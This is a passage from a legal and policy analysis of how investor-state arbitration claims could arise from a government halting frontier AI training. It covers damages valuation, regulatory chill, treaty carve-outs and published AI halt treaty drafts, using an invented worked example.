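- It can finance its plans.
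- Valuers can calculate a meaningful discount rate that includes political risk.
- Regulation is light, or its effects are predictable.

State H's training centre would meet some of these conditions. It has 14 months of accounts, and a valuer can look up what companies charge to rent AI chips. But those prices can change quickly, and future regulation of frontier AI is hard to predict. A tribunal might therefore accept DCF for the existing centre while refusing to value a second building that the developer had only planned.

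### The drilling ban in Rockhopper v. Italy

The two methods gave very different results in a dispute over Ombrina Mare, an oilfield off the Italian region of Abruzzo. Italy banned drilling within 12 miles of its coast in 2010, then exempted pending applications in 2012. In August 2014 the British company Rockhopper paid about €36 million for a group of companies, one of which had applied to produce oil from the field. The group had already spent about €18 million on exploration. At the end of 2015 Italy withdrew the exemption, and in January 2016 it rejected the application.

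In August 2022 a tribunal ruled that Italy had unlawfully expropriated Rockhopper's right to produce oil. The environment ministry had approved the project in August 2015, and under Italian law the economic development ministry then had 15 days to grant the concession. The arbitrators rejected Italy's police powers argument because they thought Italy had already settled the environmental questions by approving the project. An AI developer could make a similar argument if State H's safety reviewers had recently approved its training run.

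Rockhopper valued its loss at €275 million using a discounted cash flow analysis. Italy valued it at €13 million, based mainly on what Rockhopper had paid for the group. According to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*, the arbitrators chose €184 million, a figure from a model Rockhopper had prepared before the purchase. They trusted this model more because Rockhopper had wanted a low price at the time and had no reason to exaggerate the value. They rejected Italy's figure because the 2015 approval had turned a speculative application into a legal right.

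The tribunal added about €6.7 million for decommissioning, which brought the damages to €190.7 million, more than five times the purchase price. Italy also owed interest and costs. MercoPress's *Rockhopper could net £210m compensation from Italian government* (2022) put the total at more than £210 million.

A tribunal in the worked case could likewise ask for the forecasts that the developer's board used when it decided to build. If those forecasts were modest, the developer would have trouble defending a much higher value in the arbitration.

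An ICSID committee annulled the whole award on 2 June 2025 because the tribunal had not been properly constituted, a ground unrelated to oil or damages. The arbitrator appointed by Rockhopper had not disclosed that Italy had prosecuted him in the 1990s over his work as a lawyer. Courts had convicted him, but Italy's highest court annulled the convictions because the time limit had expired. ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* (2025) bases the annulment on the non-disclosure and on reasonable doubts about his independence in a case against Italy.

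Italy had also complained that the tribunal used a valuation method that neither side had proposed. The committee did not decide that point, so its ruling neither supports nor discredits the €184 million figure.

In October 2024, Rockhopper had bought insurance against annulment, which paid it €31 million (IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026)). It filed a new claim in September 2025, with an outside funder covering the costs (Rockhopper's *Final Results* (2026)). The new tribunal was in place by April 2026, and its president is Meg Kinnear, a former ICSID Secretary-General (IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026)). No ruling is known yet.

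### Almost $6 billion for an unbuilt mine

Tethyan, an Australian joint venture between the mining companies Barrick and Antofagasta, explored a large copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Pakistan. In November 2011 the provincial authorities refused it a mining lease. An arbitral tribunal found that Pakistan had expropriated the investment and denied it fair and equitable treatment, and that the province had refused the lease so that it could pursue its own project there.

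In July 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay Tethyan $4.087 billion in damages, $1.753 billion in interest up to the award and about $62 million in costs, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), which represented the company. Tethyan had reportedly asked for $11.43 billion (Allens' *Australian investor wins big at ICSID* (2019)). IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET, expropriation and non-impairment obligations* (2019) puts its original investment at $150 million, while the company said it had invested more than $220 million (Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019)). The damages were between 19 and 27 times the investment, before interest.

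Tethyan's expert used a variant called modern DCF. A traditional valuation accounts for risk mainly through a high discount rate. The modern method instead reduces the forecast cash flows to reflect risks such as a fall in the copper price, then discounts them at the rate for a risk-free investment. This can greatly change the valuation of a mine with a life of 50 years or more, because a high discount rate makes distant income almost worthless.

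Tethyan's expert valued the company's share at $8.5 billion by the modern method and $3.02 billion by updating an earlier traditional calculation. Pakistan's experts said the project was worth nothing, which the tribunal called "simply not credible". *A new paradigm for damage claim valuation* (Palomino and Duquesne, 2020) describes the traditional discounted cash flow (DCF) value as negative. The tribunal accepted the modern method but changed some inputs. It deducted amounts for weaknesses in Tethyan's security plans, environmental and social costs, and the chance that Pakistan would not have renewed the licence.

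In 2022 Pakistan and the companies settled. Barrick returned to develop the mine as half owner, and Antofagasta received about $900 million to leave the project.

### Whether these awards are too high

Critics object most strongly to paying for profits that nobody has earned. *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (Mehranvar, 2026) calls such profits speculative and cites Tethyan as an example. *Paying polluters* (Boyd, 2023), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, puts the average published fossil-fuel award at $600 million, five times the average in other cases. It also mentions an investor in a gas project who sought $20 billion from Canada, or $167 for every dollar invested.

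The amount an investor claims is a poor guide to what a tribunal will award. The British company Ascent Resources demanded €500 million from Slovenia over fracking and lost. Mehranvar counts 18 known awards above $1 billion, little more than 1 per cent of known cases.

Investors reply that they lost the project's market value, because they could have sold it for that amount. An exploration company may also spend money at ten sites, find something at one, and have to recover the cost of all ten from that one. If governments had to refund only the costs at the successful site, they could wait to see which projects did well and take those. This reply is persuasive in a case like Tethyan, where the authorities wanted the mine for themselves.

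This argument is weaker for a safety halt, since State H would not acquire the training centre or its income. But full reparation depends on what the investor lost, not on what the state gained, so a tribunal could still award market value. The critics' point about uncertainty also remains, because when reasonable-looking methods give values billions of dollars apart, the award depends heavily on which expert the arbitrators believe. Vattenfall's settlement avoided some of this difficulty because Germany could pay for each megawatt-hour of lost quota, but AI training has no equivalent unit with an agreed value.

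### The worked case in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Just before the halt, a buyer would have paid $15 billion for the training centre in State H. The centre cost $10 billion to build, and the developer could sell it for $6 billion if State H banned frontier training permanently. The discount rate is 12 per cent. Keeping the centre idle for 18 months costs $750 million in staff, security and other expenses.

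If the halt simply delays the centre's income by 18 months, the loss in billions of dollars is:

15 × (1 − 1.12^−1.5) ≈ 2.3

With the idle costs, the claim comes to about $3.1 billion. A tribunal that did not trust the forecasts might award only the $750 million.

A permanent ban would cost the developer $9 billion if the loss is measured by market value (the $15 billion the centre was worth minus the $6 billion resale price), and $4 billion if it is measured by money spent. Using market value would therefore more than double the award.

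Suppose the $15 billion is the present value of ten equal annual payments of about $2.65 billion. The table shows how that value changes when only the discount rate changes. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Discount rate | Value before the halt | 18-month halt, with idle costs | Permanent ban, market value | Permanent ban, money spent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 17.8 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
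| 12% | 15.0 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 13.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

A higher discount rate makes future income less valuable, which reduces the claim for a permanent ban. But it also makes waiting more expensive, which increases the claim for a temporary halt. The developer would therefore want a low rate if State H banned training permanently and a high rate if it only paused training. If both sides had already agreed that the centre was worth $15 billion, the cost of the delay alone would range from $1.6 billion at 8 per cent to $3.6 billion at 20 per cent.

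The delay formula assumes that the centre will earn as much after the halt as it would have earned before, which is optimistic because its chips age quickly. If the income from those 18 months were permanently lost, the claim would be about $4.2 billion, including idle costs.

The claim would be smaller if only part of the halt breached the treaty. Suppose reviewers reversed the capability finding in the fifth month and the tribunal held State H liable only for the remaining 13 months. The delay would then cost about $1.7 billion and the idle time about $540 million, for a total of roughly $2.3 billion.

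Interest can add a lot to any of these figures. At 5 per cent a year, compounded, an award of $3.1 billion would grow to almost $4 billion in five years.

### If a lawful halt would have come anyway

Suppose State H breached the treaty by refusing to hear the developer, but there was a 70 per cent chance that it would have ordered the same halt after a fair hearing. A tribunal might decide that the breach probably made no difference and award nothing for the halt. Or it might compensate the developer for losing a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the halt, which would reduce the $3.1 billion claim to about $930 million.

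Tribunals have accepted the reasoning behind both approaches. Eco Oro received nothing because it could not prove that Colombia's breach had caused its loss. In *Clayton v. Canada*, a family that wanted to open a quarry claimed about $443 million. The tribunal was not convinced that Canada would have approved the quarry after a fair review, and in 2019 it awarded $7 million for the lost opportunity. The ICSID tribunal in *Tethyan* also said that tribunals should reduce compensation to account for risks that would have existed without the breach.

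This could be State H's best argument on damages, especially if a halt agreement required it to act. It would be less useful if the agreement let State H choose a shorter halt, because the developer could then argue that a fair hearing would have led to one.

### Losses the developer could have avoided

An investor cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. The International Court of Justice stated this principle in its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, and investment tribunals generally accept it. If State H allowed the centre to run existing models, and the developer turned down work that would have earned it $1 billion, a tribunal could reduce the claim from $3.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

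The developer would only have to take reasonable steps. It would not have to sell its chips at a very low price or accept customers who might not pay. Germany's Constitutional Court similarly said that Vattenfall did not have to sell its quota on whatever terms its competitors offered.

### The developer's own fault

Tribunals have also reduced awards because the investor contributed to its own loss. In *MTD v. Chile*, the case about a planned town on farmland, the tribunal halved the damages because the company had not properly checked whether it could build there. Tribunals reduced damages by 25 per cent in *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2012), after an oil company transferred part of its rights without permission, and in the 2014 awards to shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos.

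In the worked case, a 25 per cent reduction would leave about $2.3 billion. State H would need evidence of serious fault by the investor that contributed to the loss, such as hiding a dangerous test result from the regulator. Building a frontier training centre with the government's permission would not normally be enough. In *Bear Creek*, the majority refused to reduce the damages over the company's poor relations with local communities, but the dissenting arbitrator, Philippe Sands, would have halved the damages.

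### Regulatory risk and the harm avoided

A buyer would pay less for a training centre if it thought a government might lawfully close it without compensation. Suppose buyers put the chance of such a permanent closure at 5 per cent a year and ignored the centre's resale value afterwards. The ten annual payments would then be worth about $12 billion instead of $15 billion, and the claim for a permanent ban would fall from $9 billion to $6 billion.

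Tribunals accept that regulatory risk affects market value. In *Rusoro*, increasing regulation of gold mining in Venezuela was one reason the tribunal rejected DCF altogether. But an investor should not receive less because buyers feared the breach it is suing over. State H would have to separate the risk of a lawful halt from the risk of an unlawful one. It would also have to avoid counting the same risk again in the discount rate or in a deduction for a halt that would have come anyway.

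No tribunal is known to have reduced an investor's damages by the value of the harm that a ban prevented. Such a reduction could be very large in an AI case. If training at the centre had a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion, more than the developer's entire claim for a permanent ban. But market value normally excludes harm to other people unless the owner has to pay for it.

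State H might therefore do better to make developers liable for the damage they cause and require them to insure against it. A buyer would subtract the cost of that insurance from the price of the centre, and a tribunal could account for it using ordinary valuation methods. The Tethyan award already included a deduction for environmental and social costs. But insurers might refuse to cover a catastrophe on that scale, and a bankrupt developer could pay only a small part of the damage, so the market price would still leave out much of the risk.

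## Whether the threat of claims deters governments

A government may hold back a legitimate measure because it fears a claim that could run to billions of dollars. Researchers call this regulatory chill. Sometimes officials never propose a ban because their lawyers have warned them about the cost. In other cases they propose one but delay it until another country's dispute is over, or they weaken or withdraw it after a company threatens to sue.

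Regulatory chill is hard to measure because a ban that nobody proposed leaves little evidence. Berge and Berger (2019) point out in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?* that neither governments nor companies have much reason to publicise a threat that worked. They also suspect that many researchers chose their cases because the government had backed down, which would make chill look more common than it is. Even in well-documented cases, the company has usually also lobbied and warned of job losses, so the effect of the threatened claim is hard to isolate. A minister may also blame a treaty for a decision made for other reasons.

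A government's decision to back down is not always a bad outcome. If a ban was protectionist or lacked good evidence, the treaty may have worked as intended.

### Canada's ban on a fuel additive

MMT is a manganese compound that raises the octane level of petrol. An American company, Ethyl, sold it in Canada through a subsidiary. In April 1996 the Canadian government introduced a bill to ban importing MMT or trading it between provinces. Carmakers said the additive damaged emission controls, and the government also cited possible harm from manganese in exhaust fumes.

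Ethyl gave notice of a NAFTA claim that September and filed it in April 1997, days before the bill became law. It demanded $201 million, according to the Government of Canada's *NAFTA* case summary. Canada objected that there had been no law to challenge when Ethyl filed. In June 1998 the tribunal let the claim continue, but it made Ethyl pay the costs of objections that the company could have avoided by waiting.

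The next month Canada agreed to lift the ban and pay Ethyl $13 million. The government said it had found no scientific evidence to justify the ban, according to the Financial Times' *Canada to pay $13m to settle imports dispute* (1998).

But Canada had just lost another case over the same ban. Alberta, supported by three other provinces, had challenged it under Canada's Agreement on Internal Trade. The agreement's *Report of the Article 1704 Panel* (1998) called the evidence on MMT's environmental impact "at best, inconclusive". In a statement reproduced by openparliament.ca, the government later told Parliament that it had lifted the ban because of the panel's ruling. The opposition NDP (1998) said ministers were afraid to let NAFTA arbitrators judge the ban.

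The panel's ruling gave Canada enough reason to lift the ban, so the case does not prove that the NAFTA claim caused the change. The claim also had not stopped Parliament from passing the ban. It does help explain why Canada paid Ethyl, since the panel was settling a dispute between governments, while Ethyl agreed to end its NAFTA claim and a separate Ontario court case.

### Tobacco packets in New Zealand and Uber in Colombia

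New Zealand's delay over plain cigarette packaging is better evidence of regulatory chill. The government was preparing a law in 2013, while Philip Morris Asia's claim against Australia was pending. It said that tobacco companies might bring similar challenges and that it would "need to manage some legal risks". Parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after Australia won.

The New Zealand government's statements and the timing both suggest that the investor claim against Australia caused much of the roughly three-year delay to New Zealand's law, though it did not prevent the law. Other countries' challenges to Australia's law at the World Trade Organization may also have contributed. But New Zealand went ahead before the WTO panel ruled in 2018, so the investor claim probably mattered more.

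The link is much weaker in Uber's dispute with Colombia. In December 2019 the country's competition authority ordered Uber to stop its ride service after a taxi business accused it of unfair competition. Uber gave notice of a claim under the trade agreement between the United States and Colombia. It left the market early in 2020 and returned within weeks with a new type of contract, under which passengers rented a car with a driver. In June 2020 an appeal court in Bogotá lifted the ban because the taxi business had sued too late. No public evidence shows that Uber's notice influenced the judges.

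### Threats over mines and oilfields

Several governments have changed course after mining or oil companies threatened to sue. Indonesia restricted open-pit mining in protected forests, then let 13 companies continue, according to Boyd. Berge and Berger consider a link to the threats plausible, given the timing and the environment minister's statement that Indonesia could not afford the compensation. In Ghana, people close to the events said the government allowed mining in protected forests because it feared for its reputation, not because it expected to lose.

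In 2017 the Canadian oil company Vermilion threatened France with a claim over a bill to end oil and gas production, and the government then weakened the bill. Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher (2025), in *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, cite this as an example of deterrence, though the sequence alone doesn't show how much the threat mattered compared with ordinary lobbying. They have more direct evidence from New Zealand, whose former climate minister acknowledged that concern about claims was part of why the country did not do more to phase out oil and gas.

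A government may also pay to avoid a dispute. Germany promised two lignite companies, RWE and LEAG, more than $4.5 billion for ending coal-fired power by 2038. Boyd reports that the finance ministry had warned in 2019 that closing the plants by regulation would increase the risk of international litigation. Germany kept the phase-out, but may have paid more for it because of that risk. Boyd, who wants states to leave investor-state arbitration, treats most of these episodes as proof that the threat of claims deters governments, but some of them support only a weaker conclusion.

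### What the statistical studies found

*Information and risk*, a dissertation by the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke, followed the spread of anti-smoking policies in 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. It used monthly data to compare policies that companies had challenged in international lawsuits with similar policies they had not challenged. The challenged policies spread more slowly while the cases were running. Interviews suggested that governments with little experience of arbitration were waiting to learn more about the risk. Once they had the information, rich countries promptly adopted the policies and developing countries did not.

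This is the best statistical evidence that a claim against one country can slow others down. But the result comes from a few disputes in one industry, and companies may challenge the rules that are hardest to pass anyway. Some developing countries also acted after the data ended. Thailand approved plain-packaging regulations in November 2018 and required all tobacco products to comply by September 2019, according to Tobacco in Australia's *International flow on effects*.

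Berge and Berger combined data on 855 claims that investors filed against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017 with data on each country's environmental regulation. Of those claims, 133 challenged environmental measures. Overall, neither pending claims nor lost cases reduced new regulation.

Within that average, countries with highly capable regulators adopted fewer environmental rules while claims were pending, and those with weak regulators adopted more. Berge and Berger had predicted the first result, reasoning that a well-organised government notices a claim and has its lawyers check similar plans. They called the second result surprising. Their later article, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (2021), again found a stronger negative relationship in states with capable bureaucracies.

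This method would miss New Zealand's delay, because the claim was against Australia. It also can't detect rules that officials never proposed, or threats that never became claims. The finding of no overall effect is therefore weaker evidence against regulatory chill than it first appears.

Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, examined what happened to regulations after investors challenged them. Of 809 treaty claims filed between 1987 and 2017, they identified 371 that disputed a specific regulation. By the end of 2018, governments had changed the regulation in the investor's favour in 88 of those cases, or 24 per cent.

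| Outcome of the claim | Cases | Regulation changed in the investor's favour | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investor won | 113 | 39 | 34.5% |
| Settled | 28 | 10 | 35.7% |
| State won | 98 | 20 | 20.4% |
| Discontinued | 14 | 3 | 21.4% |
| Still pending | 111 | 14 | 12.6% |

The study's total of 371 includes a few cases outside these categories. In another 116 cases the researchers could not tell whether the regulation had changed, so the true share could be higher.

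However, the 24 per cent does not measure how often claims cause governments to give in. It includes laws that expired and rules that national courts struck down, and governments also repeal many regulations that nobody has challenged. One Argentine emergency law, which expired in 2018, accounted for 32 claims. If all 32 are among the 88, excluding them lowers the share to about 17 per cent.

Moehlecke and colleagues think the investor's place in the economy helps explain which governments give way. They found that filing a claim reduces trade in the parts and services that companies use to make other products. A government may therefore fear losing a company's business more than losing the case. If State H's banks and hospitals relied on the developer's models, it might worry about losing those services as well as about paying the award.

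Interviews with officials have also produced mixed results, as in two Canadian studies that Berge and Berger describe. Côté spoke to more than 100 officials and found no consistent evidence of chill among regulators. Van Harten and Scott interviewed more than 50 in Ontario and found that the province had altered policies because of concern about claims. Both findings could be right, since a safety inspector may know nothing about investment treaties while a government lawyer reviews every new rule for treaty risk.

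### The $340 billion estimate for oil and gas

Tienhaara and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2022 that phasing out oil and gas could expose governments to as much as $340 billion in investor claims. The estimate assumes that governments cancel the production projects that are incompatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. It covers projects that investment treaties protect, and values them by their expected profits.

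The figure is what investors could claim, and governments would probably pay much less, partly because some investors would not sue. Boyd reports that fossil-fuel investors win 72 per cent of the cases decided on the merits, but that rate excludes claims that fail on jurisdiction.

Even so, a large potential bill could influence policy, because a finance ministry has to plan before it knows which claims will succeed. No comparable estimate is known for frontier AI. Producing one would require knowing who owns each training centre, which treaties protect the owner, and how long a halt would last.

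### Governments that went ahead

Many governments have kept a measure despite a claim against it. Canada did not allow lindane back while Chemtura was suing it, and the United States let California's MTBE ban stand during the Methanex case. South Africa kept its affirmative-action policy when an Italian mining company sued. Uruguay and Australia both kept their tobacco rules, although Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped with Uruguay's legal costs. A poor country without such help might have withdrawn its rules.

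The same government can respond differently to the threat of claims, as Germany did with Vattenfall. In 2009 the company brought an earlier claim over a coal-fired power station in Hamburg, and the city gave it a more favourable permit. Two years later Germany still closed some of Vattenfall's nuclear plants. Public pressure to act was much stronger after Fukushima than over the conditions in one permit.

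That is a reason to doubt that fear of a claim would stop a government from ordering an AI halt after a visible accident. A capability finding may give ministers less political support for resisting the threat of a lawsuit, because it could consist of test results that few voters understand, produced before anyone has been hurt.

### What a claim would mean for a small state

If State H's government spends $20 billion a year, the estimated $3.1 billion claim for an 18-month halt would equal more than 15 per cent of its annual budget. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so the same claim would equal roughly four hours of its spending. A large country might face several claims at once, though the leading American laboratories could not bring treaty claims against the United States.

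If State H thought it had a 30 per cent chance of losing, its expected cost would be about $930 million. But it would pay either nothing or the full $3.1 billion. A large country can absorb one bad result, whereas State H might have to borrow or cut public services. Boyd notes that the Tethyan award against Pakistan was larger than the grants and loans the country received after its 2022 floods.

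Such a state might also face more claims under the halt agreement than its share of the world's AI industry would suggest. Developers may choose a small country for its cheap power and own their data centres there through foreign companies, so treaties would protect a larger part of that country's industry.

### Acting too late, or lifting a halt too early

A developer could write to State H's government threatening a claim as soon as the international body began testing a suspicious model, before any halt. State H's lawyers might then ask for another test, a narrower order or more time to study the evidence. If the halt agreement obliged State H to act, ministers might dispute the finding or choose the weakest measure the agreement allowed.

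Such delays matter more for AI than for cigarette packets. New Zealand could adopt plain packaging three years late and still get most of the long-term benefit, but a developer might finish a training run in a few months and copy the model abroad, after which stopping the centre would achieve much less. State H could avoid part of the delay by having its lawyers review the halt law before any model reached the trigger. Berge and Berger suggest that some chill may be sound risk management, and the review could also give developers a fairer procedure.

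Other governments might wait for the outcome of a claim against State H before ordering their own halts. A developer with centres in ten countries could sue the first country that halted training, mainly to discourage the other nine. The Uruguay case took more than six years, far too long for governments to wait after a capability finding. A halt agreement that required all members to act at the same time would make this tactic harder to use, though countries outside it could still wait.

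Once the halt began, State H would have a financial reason to end it early. On the earlier assumptions, each additional month would add roughly $170 million to the claim, and lifting the halt after 12 months instead of 18 would reduce the claim by about $1 billion. The developer could offer to drop the rest of the claim if State H let it restart immediately.

That offer would be hard for a small state to refuse. State H would bear the whole cost of an award, while people everywhere would share the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. Its finance ministry could calculate to the nearest million how much restarting would save, but nobody could say with similar confidence how much danger another six months of the halt would avoid. The threat of a claim might usefully push State H to reopen the centre if reviewers had already reversed the finding, but the state would have the same financial incentive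 to reopen it if the danger remained.

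## How a halt agreement could exclude investor claims

A small state would have less reason to lift a halt early if the developer could not sue over it. A halt agreement could bar such claims, make them harder to win or limit what a tribunal may award. None of these provisions would help State H unless it also changed State H's older treaty with Singapore, which takes a further legal step.

### Five ways to limit a claim

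| Tool | Effect on the developer's claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carve-out | The tribunal has no power to hear it | It can also block a claim over an abusive halt |
| Exception | The tribunal hears it, and State H argues the exception as a defence | State H may still owe compensation |
| Narrower standards | The developer has to prove more | Arbitrators still interpret the wording |
| Joint filter | The tribunal dismisses it if both governments agree | The investor's home state may refuse |
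| Cap on compensation | The developer can win, but only up to a limit | State H still has to pay |

A carve-out protects State H best because, if it applies, the tribunal never considers whether the halt was fair. The developer could still argue that the order falls outside the carve-out. In the nuclear case, Germany asked for an early ruling on jurisdiction but still had to argue the entire dispute. A halt agreement should therefore require tribunals to rule on the carve-out first, within a fixed time.

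Even with an exception, State H must defend the halt at a full hearing. It may also have to pay compensation if the exception does not mention it, as Colombia found in *Eco Oro*. Explicit wording can prevent the second problem. The trade agreement between the European Union and Canada lets a government end a subsidy if its international obligations to the other party or a competent authority's order require it, and adds that the agreement's investment rules should not be read as "requiring that Party to compensate the investor therefor". Romania had no such wording in *Micula*. Similar wording about halts in a halt agreement would make it much harder for a tribunal to follow *Eco Oro*.

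Narrower standards would protect State H against only some complaints. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries, provides that a government does not breach fair and equitable treatment merely by disappointing an investor's expectations. Under that wording, the developer could not win just by quoting an investment minister's speeches, but it could still complain that State H refused to hear it.

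Investment treaties rarely cap compensation, but a cap would be easy to write. If a halt agreement limited compensation to the documented cost of keeping the centre idle, the developer could recover at most $750 million instead of the $3.1 billion estimated earlier. Arbitrators could still examine State H's conduct, and the state's finance ministry would know the maximum payout in advance.

### The tobacco clause

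The best-known carve-out for a single product is Article 29.5 of the TPP, which twelve countries signed in 2016. Health, human rights and tobacco-control groups had lobbied for it, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Is the Trans Pacific Partnership a Win for Tobacco Control?* The United States withdrew in 2017, but the other eleven countries kept the clause in the agreement that replaced the TPP.

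The clause lets a government "elect to deny the benefits" of investor arbitration for claims against its tobacco control measures. The government can do this before or after an investor files, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. Other governments can still bring a dispute about the same measure. The definition of a tobacco control measure covers rules on making, packaging, advertising, selling and using manufactured tobacco products, but not rules on tobacco leaf that has not yet reached a manufacturer.

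Because the carve-out is optional, a company can lobby the government not to use it. CPATH, a group that studies trade and health, also objected that a government that denies arbitration under this agreement can still face claims under its other agreements. When negotiators finished the TPP in 2015, Philip Morris was suing Australia under the country's treaty with Hong Kong, which the TPP would not have affected.

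An optional carve-out would work poorly for AI because State H would have to decide whether to use it just as the developer was threatening to leave the country, and each member of the halt agreement might wait to see what the others did. An automatic carve-out would spare ministers that choice. Australia's 2019 trade agreement with Indonesia, for example, automatically bars investor claims over measures "designed and implemented to protect or promote public health".

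That wording also shows that the subject matter is hard to define. Cigarettes are easy to identify, but a tribunal could take months to decide whether an order to stop AI training was "designed" to protect health. A halt agreement could avoid much of that argument by using a technical definition, such as training above a stated amount of computing power.

### The fossil-fuel exclusion

The tobacco clause excludes certain government measures. The modernised Energy Charter Treaty instead lets its members exclude a class of investments. Under terms negotiated in 2022, the European Union would have stopped protecting most new fossil-fuel investments made after 15 August 2023. Existing fossil-fuel investments would have lost protection ten years after the changes took effect. Britain also negotiated an exclusion, but both it and the European Union had given notice to leave by the time the treaty's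 members adopted the new text in December 2024.

The ten-year period would defeat the purpose of an AI exclusion. A coal plant may run for forty years, so ending its protection after ten still matters. But AI chips may be worth little after five years, so the old protection could cover the whole useful life of every chip a developer owned when the halt agreement was made.

Excluding a class of investments also removes more protection than a halt requires. If State H's treaty no longer protected frontier training centres, the government could seize the building for an unrelated reason and the Singapore company would have no treaty claim. Most centres can also run finished models for customers, so the parties would dispute whether a particular building was a training centre. Excluding only the halt order would be simpler and would leave the investment protected against other government actions.

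### What India and Israel agreed in 2026

A treaty between India and Israel that took effect in July 2026 combines several of these tools. According to WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026), the treaty excludes taxation, subsidies, government procurement, measures by local governments and activities before an investment is made. It also replaces the usual promise of fair and equitable treatment with a closed list of breaches, which includes denying an investor justice, seriously violating due process, singling the investor out without good reason and subjecting it to "manifestly abusive or manifestly arbitrary treatment".

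If State H and Singapore had signed the same text, the developer could not sue over a second centre it had only planned, or over the loss of a subsidy. The treaty would not apply if a provincial authority ordered the halt, as the authority in Hesse did with RWE's reactors. The developer could no longer bring a claim solely because State H had broken its expectations, but it could still argue that stopping the centre without a hearing was a fundamental breach of due process.

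The treaty requires investors to spend three years seeking a remedy in the local courts before going to arbitration. State H's 18-month halt would be over by then, so ministers would feel less pressure from a treaty claim while deciding whether to lift it. The holding company would also need substantial business activities in Singapore.

The treaty also bans outside funding of claims. WilmerHale says investors used such funding in about 16 per cent of the ICSID cases registered between 2022 and 2025. The firm, which represents parties in such cases, warns that the ban will keep some investors with real losses out of arbitration. A small supplier bankrupted by the halt might need a funder, though a developer that can afford a $10 billion centre does not.

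State H's strongest protection would be the security clause. If a government asserts that it acted to protect essential security, no tribunal may review that decision, according to S. Horowitz & Co.'s *Israel-India Bilateral Investment Agreement Enters Into Force*. The clause would defeat almost any claim over an AI halt, including one by a developer that State H had shut down to help a local rival.

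### Letting the two governments decide

A joint filter checks the host state without leaving the whole question to arbitrators. The United States uses one for taxes in its 2012 model treaty. An investor who says that a tax amounts to expropriation must first ask the tax authorities of both countries whether it does. The claim can go ahead unless both authorities agree within 180 days that the tax is not an expropriation.

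The same model treaty has a filter for financial stability. When a government defends a measure as necessary to protect its financial system, it can ask the financial authorities of both countries to decide whether the defence is valid. Their joint decision binds the tribunal. If they reach no joint decision within 120 days, the tribunal decides and may not hold the lack of one against either side.

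China and Australia extended the idea to public welfare measures in their 2015 trade agreement. A government facing a claim can issue a "public welfare notice" stating that its measure is non-discriminatory and protects health, safety, the environment, public morals or public order. The two governments then consult for 90 days, and a tribunal must follow any decision they reach.

In the worked case, this would give Singapore a large say in whether an American developer could sue State H. Singapore might have little interest in the centre, or might come under pressure from Washington. It could also hesitate to help State H if Singaporean companies had similar investments elsewhere. Investor arbitration was partly meant to keep home governments out of such disputes, and a filter would involve them again.

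A filter between two countries also works poorly when many countries halt training at once. If shareholders from five countries sued State H, five pairs of governments could reach different conclusions about the same order. A halt agreement could instead let one body decide for all its members.

### What the published drafts say about investors

The most detailed public draft of a halt agreement does not mention investor claims. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². A technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities in a run it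 was monitoring.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not provide for investor claims. Its article on disputes covers only complaints between governments. A government must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but a developer has no right to a hearing. The draft also does not specify how a halt would affect existing investment treaties. This omission may reflect limited legal expertise, as the draft includes a warning that its authors are "not well-versed in international law".

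Some of the draft's provisions would weaken an expropriation claim anyway. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models under supervision, so a large data centre would still have an income. Other provisions would strengthen a claim. If the agreement's council, made up of the United States and China, found that State H had broken the rules, it could require State H to give up AI hardware. A country that left the agreement would have to send its large chip clusters abroad or disable them permanently. In both cases a private owner could lose its chips because of its host government's actions, which looks far more like expropriation than an 18-month pause does.

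Scher and colleagues discuss paying for chips, but they do not propose paying developers for training they had to stop. They suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, with compensation, to move chips to monitored sites. Governments could also buy chips or offer owners cheap electricity for moving them. These payments are meant to encourage owners to reveal hidden chips.

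In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a stricter ban with the same gap. His draft also sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations, but it would prohibit possessing and using AI systems above the limit as well as developing them. A developer would therefore also lose its finished models and the income from them, which would strengthen its claim. None of the draft's obligations provides for compensation, and its article on disputes again covers only governments. The draft also lets countries adopt stricter rules, so a tribunal might have to separate losses caused by the treaty from losses caused by those rules.

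### A sample clause

The following illustrative clause does not come from any treaty or published draft. It assumes that a Technical Body makes capability findings and that the parties have appointed a separate Certification Panel in advance.

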